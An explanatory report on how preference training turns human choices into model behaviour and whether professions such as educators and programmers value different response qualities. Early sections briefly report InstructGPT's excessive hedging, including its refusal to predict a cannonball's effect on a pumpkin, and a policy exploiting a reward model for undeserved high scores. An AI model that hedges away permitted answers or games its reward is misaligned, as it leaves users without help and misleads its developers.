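# What different professions value in AI model responses, and what this means for preference training

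## How does preference training turn people's choices into a model's behaviour?

Preference training is a stage in building an AI language model in which developers adjust the model using judgments about which of two responses is better. The model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. That alone produces a system that continues a passage but often does not answer the question in it. Developers call the later stages post-training, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into imitation of good example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference training covers what a program cannot easily check, such as whether an explanation is clear or how much detail is enough. People differ on these matters, and they may differ by occupation,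 so a teacher and a programmer comparing the same two answers could be looking for different things.

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses two models. The reward model learns to predict which response people will choose. The policy is the language model that users talk to, and developers train it to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so it learns from people's choices only through those scores.

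### From a choice to a score

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person chose. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA had three to five annotators judge most pairs. Each annotator picked one of seven options and wrote a justification. Six options ranged from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no tie, and the seventh was "neither response is valid". The guidelines ranked following the instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. If two responses tied on everything else, annotators were to choose the shorter one. The labels therefore reflect the priorities set by the guidelines as well as the annotators' own.

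Some choices never reach training. Wang and colleagues dropped the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most widely and excluded pairs whose averaged preference was zero, which made up 22% of the samples. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but it will also tend to remove any pairs on which two professions disagree because they want different things.

To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and predicts the choice from the gap between the scores:

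P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A. A gap of one point in A's favour gives about 73%, and a gap of three about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has no meaning on its own. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that a person will choose A.

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

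loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's. The push is strong where the reward model had the pair the wrong way round and weak where it already predicted the choice with confidence. Over many thousands of pairs the reward model picks up whatever patterns in the text predict people's choices, and it can then score responses that nobody has judged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It also cautions that the Bradley-Terry model is a local approximation, and that using it does not commit anyone to the view that human values are a single number.

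The formula has no term for who made the choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Most comparisons got a label from only one contractor, to keep costs down. The prompts came mainly from users of OpenAI's models, though the contractors wrote some themselves. The reward model received the prompt, the responses and the ranking. If a contractor's profession affected the ranking, it was hidden context, meaning something that shapes a choice without appearing in the data.

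### From a score to behaviour

In the last step the policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(prompt, response) − β · KL(policy, reference)

The reference is the language model before this step, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those in its training data, and without it the policy will find odd texts that get high scores they don't deserve.

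This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The best policy gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For any two responses it follows that

policy's odds of A against B = reference odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Under Bradley-Terry, e^(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that a person chooses A over B. The exact solution therefore multiplies the policy's old odds of A over B by the people's odds raised to the power 1/β. Suppose 60% of annotators choose A, giving odds of 1.5. With β at 1, the policy's odds are multiplied by 1.5. With β at 0.1, they are multiplied by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A modest majority among annotators can therefore turn into near-uniform behaviour in the model. Actual training runs do not reach the exact solution,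 and the reward model is only an estimate, so the arithmetic is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

InstructGPT probably learned to hedge too much from its labellers' choices. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. Labellers may then have favoured responses that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. They did not test this explanation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, gives a related warning. If the same workforce labels the training data and judges the finished model, a good result shows that the model fits those workers' judgments, but not whether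 those judgments capture what matters.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. They rearranged the exact solution to express a response's reward as β · log(policy probability / reference probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so developers can apply the resulting loss directly to the policy. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Lambert judges DPO to be slightly behind reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, though its simplicity keeps it in wide use. The change of method makes little difference to the question of professions, because DPO still assumes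 Bradley-Terry and fits one implicit reward to everybody's choices.

### What it means to weigh a quality more

A reward model's score comes without reasons. To say what a group of people values, one has to break the score into qualities, meaning describable properties of a response. Let f(prompt, response) be a list of numbers, one for how much of each quality the response has, and let w_g be the list of weights that group g puts on them. The group's reward is then a weighted sum:

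r_g = w_g · f(prompt, response)

Put into Bradley-Terry, this says that the group's choice depends on how much the two responses differ in each quality, multiplied by the group's weight on that quality:

P_g(A over B) = sigmoid(w_g · (f(A) − f(B)))

"Educators weigh critical analysis more than programmers do" means that the entry for critical analysis is larger in w_educators than in w_programmers. If responses A and B differ only in that A contains more critical analysis, and both weights are positive, both groups will tend to choose A, educators more often. Educators can still choose the less critical response when it is much better in some other way. However, doubling every weight in a group's list makes its choices more consistent without changing how it ranks responses. If educators had larger weights on everything, they might just be more consistent in their choices, so a difference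 in what two groups value has to show in the proportions among their weights.

A weighted sum is a simplification because it cannot express, for instance, that detail helps up to a point and then gets in the way. But there is some evidence that it captures most of what is predictable about people's choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that redescribes data in terms of a few active features, to find how the responses within pairs differ. They then predicted people's choices from a weighted sum of those features. Across the datasets they studied, the sum achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance.

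Movva and colleagues also distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a quality on which the paired responses in a dataset differ; if both responses in every pair are equally specific, annotators' choices can't show whether they value specificity. An expressed preference is a quality that predicts which response the annotators chose. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised actionable steps over abstract advice about mindset had a win rate 17 percentage points higher, with length held fixed. Responses that framed things optimistically and left out critique had a win rate 12 points higher. Overall, the annotators seem to have favoured something like specificity and marked down something like critical analysis. These are averages, so they could hide a profession with the opposite preferences.

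### Four qualities, defined for raters

Weights mean little if two raters understand a quality differently. The definitions below are for comparing two responses to the same prompt. For each quality, the rater marks which response has more of it, or marks neither.

| Quality | What the rater asks | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | How many parts of the request, stated or plainly implied, does the response deal with? | Length; material that the request gave no reason to include |
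| Critical analysis | Does the response examine a claim, an assumption or a piece of reasoning, and give grounds for its verdict? | A negative tone; a stock caveat |
| Specificity | How much of the response is tied to this case, so that it would have to change if the details of the prompt changed? | Technical vocabulary; precise facts with no bearing on the case |
| Debugging help | Where the prompt reports something that fails, how far does the response take the person towards a working repair, by locating the fault, explaining the failure or supplying a correction? | General advice on good practice; a correction that does not work |

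In one example from the guidelines by Wang and colleagues, a request for a five-day surfing itinerary in Portugal has four parts: the response should be an itinerary, cover five days, be set in Portugal and focus on surfing. Some qualities of a response overlap. For example, naming the exact line that causes an error makes a response both more specific and more useful for debugging. If these two qualities always rise together in a dataset, nobody can tell from people's choices which one they were rewarding.

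People can choose different responses because they give different weights to the same qualities. Suppose someone posts a function that fails and asks for help, without saying whether they are learning to program or trying to finish a job. Response A hints at where to look and explains the concept that the code gets wrong. Response B names the faulty line and supplies the fix. Both are correct, and they are about equally comprehensive. Response A has more critical analysis, since it examines the assumption behind the code, while Response B is more specific and gives more debugging help. A person who puts most weight on critical analysis will choose A, a person who puts most weight on debugging help will choose B, and neither has misjudged the responses. Whether teachers tend to make the first choice and working programmers the second would have to be measured. A reward model without information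 about the chooser still has to give the pair a single difference in score, and we can calculate how disagreement between groups affects that difference.

### Three meanings of "expert"

In studies of expert preferences, "expert" can refer to at least three things: the person's job, the subject of the prompt, or the ability to detect errors. A dataset may be labelled "expert", for example, because its questions are about law or medicine. A job title suggests an ability to detect errors but does not guarantee it. A history teacher judging the failing function is an educator by job, is working on a programming prompt, and might not notice that a proposed fix would crash.

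A person's job is the group g, and it matters if it changes the weights w_g. The subject is part of the prompt, and it changes which qualities a response can have; an answer about the causes of a war, for example, can't offer debugging help. The ability to detect errors affects how accurately a person perceives f. Two people with identical weights will choose differently if one sees that response B's fix is broken and the other assumes it works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. That labeller may value correctness as much as anyone else but be unable to tell that the answer is wrong.

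Data collectors have mostly treated expertise in this last sense, as a problem of quality control. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip items they lacked the expertise for, and Wang and colleagues told annotators to search the internet when unsure whether an answer was correct. Neither instruction addresses cases where two competent people see the same facts and want different responses.

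The remaining questions are whether the weights differ by profession, once the subject of the prompt and the ability to spot errors are held fixed, and whether such a difference matters for a shared reward model. It may not, because groups with different weights can still agree on most pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found early evidence that different groups can share a reward model. When they split their labellers into five groups, reward models trained on four of the groups predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. But the labellers were all contractors hired for the same project, and they were not grouped by profession.

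## Does a person's profession change which response they choose, and how can one tell?

Profession does seem to change which response people choose. The best direct evidence comes from Scale AI, a company that labels data for AI developers. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed a year of prompts and nineteen months of votes from the company's own chat application. The results suggest an effect that is statistically clear but small on average, and they don't establish which qualities of the responses explain it.

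### Votes from twelve professions

The application gives Scale's contributors access to models from many developers, which they use for work or personal tasks. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), they take part unpaid and regard the free access as a perk. The application occasionally offers them a side-by-side comparison, which Scale calls a battle. In the procedure described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), one response comes from the model the person was already using and the other from another model. The models' names stay hidden until the person picks the left response, the right response, "both good" or "both bad". The application then suggests switching to the winner.

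Gu and colleagues took the most recent job title from each voter's resume and had a language model sort the titles into 12 professions. These labels are rough, but they are based on resumes rather than guessed from the prompt.

The professions used the models for different things. Across 583,043 opening prompts, problem solving made up 71% of software engineers' requests, 58% for people in data, IT and cybersecurity, and 52% for engineers and scientists. Legal and policy professionals asked for writing and editing (32%) more often than for information (29%). The professions' questions also differed within a single subject. Healthcare professionals wrote 11% of all health prompts, but about 24% of those on surgery and under 3% of those on sleep and fatigue. Professionals also asked harder questions in their own field. A classifier rated 61% of medical professionals' in-field prompts as high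 difficulty, and 51% of legal professionals'. These differences matter for the votes because each person judged responses to their own prompts.

The preference data came from 108,176 battle prompts. To test whether profession affected the votes, Gu and colleagues compared two statistical models. The simpler one builds on the formula behind Scale's leaderboard:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ · style difference)

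Here β_A is the overall strength of the language model that wrote response A, and the style difference covers length, formatting and loading time. The larger statistical model adds the voter's profession. The test statistic is the likelihood ratio,

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with profession − log-likelihood without it)

where the log-likelihood measures how well the fitted probabilities match the votes. Extra parameters always improve the fit a little. If profession made no difference, LR would come out at around the number of parameters added, which was 209. Gu and colleagues got 392.62, and 304.65 when they also controlled for the prompt's topic. Chance alone would produce figures that high less than once in a thousand tries.

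The paper doesn't explain where 209 comes from, but it equals 11 × 19, which is the number you get if each of 12 professions has its own strengths for 20 language models, with one profession and one model as reference points. If so, the test picks up whether lawyers, for example, rate a particular model higher relative to other models than other voters do.

### How big is the effect?

With this many votes, even a slight difference between professions will pass a significance test. Dividing LR by twice the number of battles gives the average improvement per vote:

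392.62 / (2 × 108,176) ≈ 0.0018 nats

A nat is the unit of log-likelihood when using natural logarithms. Assigning each response a 50% chance gives a loss of 0.693 nats per vote. Knowing the voter's profession improves predictions by about a quarter of one percent of that amount.

Even this overstates the effect of profession, since 209 useless parameters would have produced more than half of the improvement. Subtracting 209 from LR leaves about 184, or 0.00085 nats per battle. Near even odds, shifting the probability of a choice by d improves the log-likelihood by about 2d² nats, so the remainder corresponds to profession typically moving a 50% chance to about 52%. Holding the prompt's topic fixed reduces the remainder from 184 to 96, so even a fairly coarse control for what people were asking about removes nearly half of the effect beyond chance.

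These figures assume that the test included all 108,176 battles, which Gu and colleagues do not state. If it included only half, the typical shift would be about three percentage points instead of two. The test also treats votes as independent, but repeat votes from one person reflect the same tastes, which makes differences between groups look somewhat more certain than they are. A few very active users are unlikely to be driving the result, since Scale AI reported in 2025 that about 60% of participants had taken part in three or fewer battles, and that people with fewer than 20 accounted for 95.3% of the activity.

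The Akaike information criterion, a common rule for choosing between statistical models, gives another reason not to rush into building something separate for each profession. It requires an improvement of more than two units of LR for every added parameter. The 209 added parameters would need to improve LR by more than 418, but they improved it by only 392.62. So a leaderboard with separate scores for every profession would probably predict new votes slightly worse than a single leaderboard, even though the professions do differ, because the separate scores would be too noisy. Pulling each profession's scores part of the way towards the average might fix this.

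An average shift of two points could hide much larger gaps in particular areas. Gu and colleagues examined one area, coding, where they had 32,535 battles. They computed one set of Elo ratings (the strengths β on a more familiar scale) from software engineers' votes and another from everybody else's. All four models in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family scored markedly higher among the software engineers.

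This is the study's most suggestive result about programmers, but it is hard to interpret. The comparison group was every other profession, so data scientists and security specialists counted as non-experts, though many of them write code for a living. The engineers probably also asked for different kinds of code. Software and data professionals wrote 30% of all technology prompts, but half of those about running large server clusters and only 19% of those about building and training AI models.

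The larger limitation is that the study measures which models people prefer, but not why. Engineers might favour a Claude model because it finds bugs, explains less, or writes code that runs the first time. The test seems to have used the same style weights, γ, for every profession, so if lawyers minded long answers more than engineers did, wordy models would have scored lower among lawyers. Length matters a good deal in this pool. Scale AI found that a response 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale has enough votes to let γ vary by profession, which would give direct evidence about length and formatting at least.

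Outsiders can't tell whether a person's profession changes which response they choose, because Scale AI's policy is to withhold the votes behind its rankings. Scale also sells data labelling, so it would benefit if developers believed they needed votes sorted by profession. This makes independent replication more valuable than usual, though it isn't a reason to dismiss Scale's numbers.

### Rankings by prompt and by age

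Arena (2026), the public site formerly called LMArena where anyone can compare two anonymous models, has another large collection of votes and publishes rankings under occupational headings. These rankings don't show whether a voter's profession affects their choice, because they sort votes by whether the prompt is associated with a profession, regardless of the voter's job. Arena explained that its category rankings generally use the same method as the overall ranking, restricted to conversations in that category. A legal ranking would therefore include a tenant's vote on a question about a lease but exclude a lawyer's vote on a question about holiday plans.

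The two ways of sorting can give very different groups of people. In Scale's data, legal professionals wrote under 4% of the prompts about law and policy. If Arena's visitors are like Scale's, a ranking based on legal prompts mostly reflects what non-lawyers think of legal answers. Anthropic attached a similar caveat to a report that sorted conversations with its model Claude by occupation, as Belshaw notes in *The occupational classification of a conversation does not necessarily mean the user*. Occupational rankings can show which model does well on a kind of task, but not whether lawyers and teachers would disagree about the same answer.

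HUMAINE, a study by the research-recruitment company Prolific, recorded voters' demographics but not their jobs. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK, balanced by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then compared the models on four specific dimensions and overall. The statistical analysis gave each of the 28 language models a strength score shared across all groups, plus adjustments for each demographic group, and pulled the adjustments towards the average where there was little data.

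Age was the main source of disagreement. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Ranks exaggerate differences between models that are nearly tied, as many of the lower-ranked ones were. Participants also picked their own topics, so some of the gap between young and old may come from what they talked about.

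The result matters for Showdown because age and occupation are correlated. If the software engineers in Scale's pool are younger than the healthcare workers, a difference between generations will look like a difference between professions. Gu and colleagues controlled for topic and style but report no control for age or country. The pool had a median age of 31 and large contingents from Asia, North America and Europe. HUMAINE can't show whether occupation matters more or less than age.

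### From choices to weights on qualities

A vote records only which response someone chose, so researchers have to infer the qualities behind it before they can say that educators put more weight on critical analysis. They have usually named some qualities in advance, such as politeness or humour, and checked whether people prefer responses that have more of them. This misses any quality that nobody thought to name. Movva and colleagues instead identified the qualities from the responses themselves, in three steps.

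The method first converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers produced by a language model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting response B's embedding from response A's gives a numerical record of how the two differ, but no person can read it. A sparse autoencoder is therefore trained to re-express this record using 32 features, from which it must reconstruct the original as closely as possible. On average, only four features may be active per pair, which pushes each feature towards representing one recognisable kind of difference. A positive value means that A has more of whatever the feature represents, a negative value means that B does, and zero means that the feature isn't relevant to the pair.

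The features don't have names yet. For each one, Movva and colleagues showed a language model five pairs of responses with large values and had it describe how the responses differed, for example that one uses emojis. To test the description, they had another language model use it alone to judge which response in each of 300 further pairs had more of the feature. They discarded the feature if these judgments didn't correlate with its actual values. On average across seven datasets, they kept about 20 of the 32 features. The average correlation across all features was only 0.33, so the descriptions are best treated as rough labels.

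Only in the last step do people's choices come in. For each feature j, a logistic regression predicts whether the person chose A:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β_j · z_j + γ · length difference)

Here z_j is the feature's value for the pair and β_j is the weight to be estimated. The length term is needed because many features, such as giving a lot of detail, also make a response longer. Without it, a preference for long answers would look like a preference for all of those features. To make β_j easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert it into a change in win rate, meaning how much more often a response is chosen when it has more of the feature than the other response and both are the same length.

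Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how accurately the features predict people's choices. AUC is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a random pair in which the person chose A than to a random pair in which they chose B, so guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. They kept 84% of the full embeddings' improvement over guessing, so reducing 1,536 numbers to a few features lost little accuracy. Results varied widely by dataset. The features recovered 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena's votes, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset. An analysis of professions based on these features could therefore describe one dataset well and miss most of what drives choices in another.

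The features also partly match the reasons people give. Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices in writing, and the method never used those explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four most active features for that pair of responses. The figure was 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random, so many of the matches must be loose. Still, the gap suggests that the method often finds what people noticed.

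The same regression can test whether groups differ. Each group g gets its own offset, so its weight becomes β_j + δ_{j,g}, and a likelihood-ratio test checks whether the offsets improve the fit. Movva and colleagues did this for age, country, education, gender and politics in Community Alignment. People with different levels of education put different weights on prose versus bullet points, and on practical suggestions versus ethical or systemic critique. Movva and colleagues did not test profession, but the second contrast is their closest result to a difference between professions because it resembles specificity versus critical analysis.

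The researchers also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, including most mathematics and coding. People may choose between answers to such prompts mainly by correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to capture. The published method is therefore of almost no use for studying debugging help. Estimating a weight for debugging help would require a feature that records whether the repaired code runs.

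A regression can't estimate how much annotators value a quality if the responses they compare don't differ in it. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations touching on their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in tone, style and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model, prompted to write four responses reflecting diverse values, and differed in content, such as whether they were optimistic or critical. If teachers had labelled one dataset and programmers the other, the two groups would have seemed to value different things because they had been offered different choices.

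### What can pass for a difference in values

Movva and colleagues found that people on Reddit favoured responses that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, while annotators for the Community Alignment dataset disfavoured them. Redditors may value criticism more, but the two datasets also differed in their prompts, their responses and how people expressed their preferences. Any of these differences could also explain the reversal, and comparisons between professions regularly have the same problem.

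Prompts are probably the biggest problem. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one example, someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and got a response about renting clothes to spare the environment. The examples suggest that annotators were rejecting irrelevant responses, so the negative weight shows little about what they think of sustainability. Similarly, a programmer who mostly asks for working commands may show a low weight on critical analysis because critique rarely helps with those requests.

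Controlling for topic only partly solves this, because two people can ask about the same topic at different levels of difficulty, and difficulty affects which model people prefer. Scale AI found that versions of Claude with extended thinking, which work through a problem at length before answering, beat the versions without it on harder prompts but had little advantage on easier ones. A profession whose members ask harder questions will therefore tend to favour the thinking versions, even if they want the same things from a response as everyone else.

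A difference in the ability to detect errors can also look like a difference in values. If teachers miss a subtle bug in the more readable of two responses and programmers spot it, an analysis that leaves out correctness will make it look as if the teachers value clear explanation more. Missed errors seem to be common. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li and colleagues, 2024) compared people's choices with those of language models. According to Petrova and colleagues' summary, people were less sensitive to errors and gave priority to responses that agreed with their stance, while advanced models put more emphasis on correctness. The language models in that comparison are now old, but the finding about people is not obviously out of date. Petrova and colleagues also cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that human feedback under-represents factual errors and that an assertive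 tone biases it.

Different instructions can make professions appear to have different preferences even when they don't. If programmers worked under the tie-breaking rule of Wang and colleagues, which favours the shorter response, while teachers on another project followed guidelines that rewarded thorough explanation, the programmers would appear to value brevity, but nobody could tell from the votes whether they did.

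The practices of the firms that recruit annotators may have similar effects. One firm might recruit the teachers and another the programmers, and the two firms might differ in their training, pay and quality checks. Paying by the item encourages quick judgments, which probably depend more on a response's length and layout. Dropping annotators who often disagree with the majority makes a group look more united than the profession it came from. These effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much they matter for comparisons between professions.

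Something similar could happen in Showdown if people prefer the models they are used to. Showdown hides the models' names during a battle but reveals them afterwards, so regular users can learn to recognise a model's style. An engineer who works with Claude all day might prefer a response partly because it looks familiar.

### Having several professions judge the same pairs

Having members of each profession judge the same pairs rules out most of these explanations. If educators and programmers see the same prompts and responses, follow the same guidelines and come through the same recruiter, none of those things can explain a difference in their choices.

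Even when two professions judge the same pairs of responses, one may notice errors that the other misses. Researchers can avoid this by checking every response beforehand and using only pairs in which both are correct. They can also keep some flawed responses and tell a random half of each profession what the flaws are. If educators and programmers disagree when they haven't been told about a bug but agree when they have, the disagreement was about error detection. If they still disagree when told, that is better evidence that they give different weight to the qualities of a response. Researchers still have to match the groups on age and country or include both in the analysis.

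The qualities also have to vary independently of one another and of length across the pairs. It helps to write some pairs for this purpose, such as the hint and the fix for the failing function described earlier, with both responses the same length.

The weighted-sum model can then be fitted to the choices, with length added to the list of qualities. Greater consistency alone can raise all of a group's weights, so two versions of the model should be compared. In the first, educators and programmers each have their own five weights, for four qualities and length, which makes ten parameters. In the second, they share five weights, and a single multiplier lets the groups differ in consistency, which makes six. A likelihood ratio test with four degrees of freedom then tests whether the proportions among the weights differ between the groups. This test is much more focused than one with 209 parameters,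 and it bears directly on what each group values.

Such a study needn't be enormous if the difference is large. Suppose that 60% of educators choose the response with more critical analysis, and 50% of programmers do. The number of judgments needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A slightly more careful formula gives 388, so about 390 independent judgments per group are enough. Testing four qualities at once, with the 5% divided among them, raises this to about 550. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more judgments, about 1,560 per group to tell 55% from 50% and about 9,800 to tell 52% from 50%, a gap about as small as the typical shift in Showdown.

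The 390 judgments per group must be independent, but in practice each person judges many pairs. If everyone gives m judgments, and two judgments by the same person have correlation ρ, the required number has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgments each and a correlation of 0.05, the 390 becomes about 760, or 38 people per group. With a correlation of 0.2, it becomes about 1,870, or 94 people per group. Asking each person for more judgments helps less and less. At a correlation of 0.2, a study with fewer than 78 people per group can't match 390 independent judgments, however many each person gives. A study also needs a good number of different pairs, since even a thousand people judging one pair reveal only their preferences about that pair.

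A drawback of this design is that people judge answers to questions they didn't ask, whereas in Showdown they judged answers to their own. Professions may differ partly in what their members need answers for, and a teacher comparing two fixes for somebody else's code has no lesson to prepare and no deadline. It would help to state with each prompt who is asking and why, and to draw prompts from the real work of both professions and have both groups judge all of them. Votes from everyday use would still be worth collecting, to check that the differences also appear when people care about the answer.

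Existing votes can't easily show whether profession affects which response people choose, even where the voters' jobs are known. According to the note accompanying Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a release of 128,287 comparisons from Arena, prompts are almost never reused across pairs of models, so different people have rarely judged responses to the same prompt. No published study seems to have asked educators and programmers to judge the same pairs of responses. Anyone comparing the two professions therefore has to rely on separate studies of teachers and programmers, which also used different prompts, responses and instructions.

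## What do educators look for in a response?

Educators choosing a response for a student tend to prefer one that addresses what the student needs at that moment, and they sometimes mark down correct material that goes beyond that need. There is much less evidence that they simply want more content, or that they favour critical analysis in the response itself. The evidence comes from separate studies of law professors, education specialists and programming teachers, and these groups don't always want the same things.

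### Law professors choosing between short answers

The closest thing to a set of preference pairs from teachers comes from contract law. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools who all taught from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions that students typically ask in office hours, and the researchers picked forty, ten each about particular cases or statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical situations and policy.

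Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written, spending about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, both Google systems, answered all forty questions, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. Both systems were told to write 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the question needed it, to match the length of the professors' model answers.

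The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. In each of 2,918 comparisons, they picked the answer they would rather give to a student, with no ties allowed. They chose the AI answer over a colleague's about 75% of the time, and even the judge who chose it least often did so 56% of the time. On average, they flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of professors' answers. This is a weak test of professors against machines, because professors working from memory in three minutes were not writing the best answers they could. But it suggests that what teachers write under time pressure is a poor guide to what they would choose.

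Salinas and colleagues also found that length was the text feature that best predicted the choice. Other features being equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other (on a logarithmic scale) had about 1.9 times the odds of being chosen, which raises an even chance to about 65%. Answers with more questions and more scaffolding (support that helps students work something out for themselves) were chosen less often. So were answers that were easier to read, as measured by a formula based on word and sentence length. These are correlations, and the AI answers were chosen more often than the features predicted, so the content probably mattered too.

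The professors might have preferred longer answers because they were more comprehensive. All the answers were short, so an extra forty words might hold the one exception that the student needs to know about. We can't infer from this how the professors would have judged a 600-word answer. Access to more material didn't help. NotebookLM won only 42% of its comparisons with Gemini, even on questions that the casebook answers.

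The study hardly tests whether professors reward critical analysis. Its measure of "reasoning nuance" had no detectable effect, but the researchers computed it from wording and sentence structure alone, so it can't distinguish a good argument from a bad one that uses similar words.

### Judging analysis when opposite answers can both be good

In law, two people can reach opposite conclusions and both answer well. One of the forty questions concerns an aunt who promises her nephew a monthly stipend if he quits his part-time job to study. The student wants to know whether the promise has consideration, the thing given in exchange that makes a promise legally binding. The professor who submitted the question marked it as depending on a vague standard. Salinas and colleagues hold that people answer such questions well by reasoning carefully, addressing the ambiguity and reaching a defensible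 conclusion. Someone comparing responses can therefore prefer one even if they would have reached the opposite conclusion.

If professors do judge analysis in this way, they should often agree about which answer is better, even where the law doesn't settle the question. When two judges compared the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a professor, they agreed on average about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and on hypotheticals. Salinas and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared professional standard, because agreement was higher than the minimum possible given Gemini's share of the votes. But agreement can never fall below that minimum, so exceeding it is only weak evidence of a shared standard.

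A better comparison is with judges who share a liking for AI answers and nothing else. If each of them independently picks the AI answer 75% of the time, two judges will agree with probability

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

The 65% on hypotheticals is barely above this, while the 77% on policy questions is well above it. Policy questions, such as why contract law disfavours punitive damages, rarely have one right answer. The professors therefore seem able to recognise a good argument without a correct conclusion to check it against. Salinas and colleagues report that a separate analysis of correlations between judges also supports a shared standard.

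The evidence is still narrow. Only ten of the forty questions were labeled as ones where the law left the answer unclear, and eight of the ten hypotheticals were labeled as ones where it was clear. The judges were instructed to consider clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, and then to go with their overall judgment, so their votes don't show how much that judgment depended on the quality of the argument.

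### What education specialists say they want

Education specialists do put critical thinking near the top of their priorities when asked directly. For *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study in German. In a Delphi study, experts see the group's answers and can then revise their own. In the first round, a workshop of ten specialists from fields such as educational science, media pedagogy and inclusion research produced 48 principles for AI in teaching. In the second, 23 experts rated the importance of each principle from 1 to 9. Autenrieth counted a principle as agreed if at least 70% of them gave it an 8 or a 9 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point, and 29 principles passed. The third round offered 17 experts reworded principles and concrete alternatives, and two more principles passed.

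The experts agreed on all seven principles about how people learn. They wanted AI to help learners build knowledge for themselves, promote critical thinking, encourage creativity, tolerate errors, leave room for experiment, allow time for deep learning and make its own reasoning transparent. Comprehensiveness is not among the seven. When the experts ranked four profiles for an AI system, none put the achievement-oriented one first, and 82% put it last.

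A response can promote critical thinking without supplying much critical analysis. For instance, a response that shows a student several examples and asks what they have in common contains little critical analysis by the earlier definition, but it may get the student to do some. A line-by-line critique of the student's argument contains plenty of analysis but may leave the student with nothing to do. The Delphi experts endorsed getting students to think critically, but that doesn't imply they would choose the response with more critical analysis.

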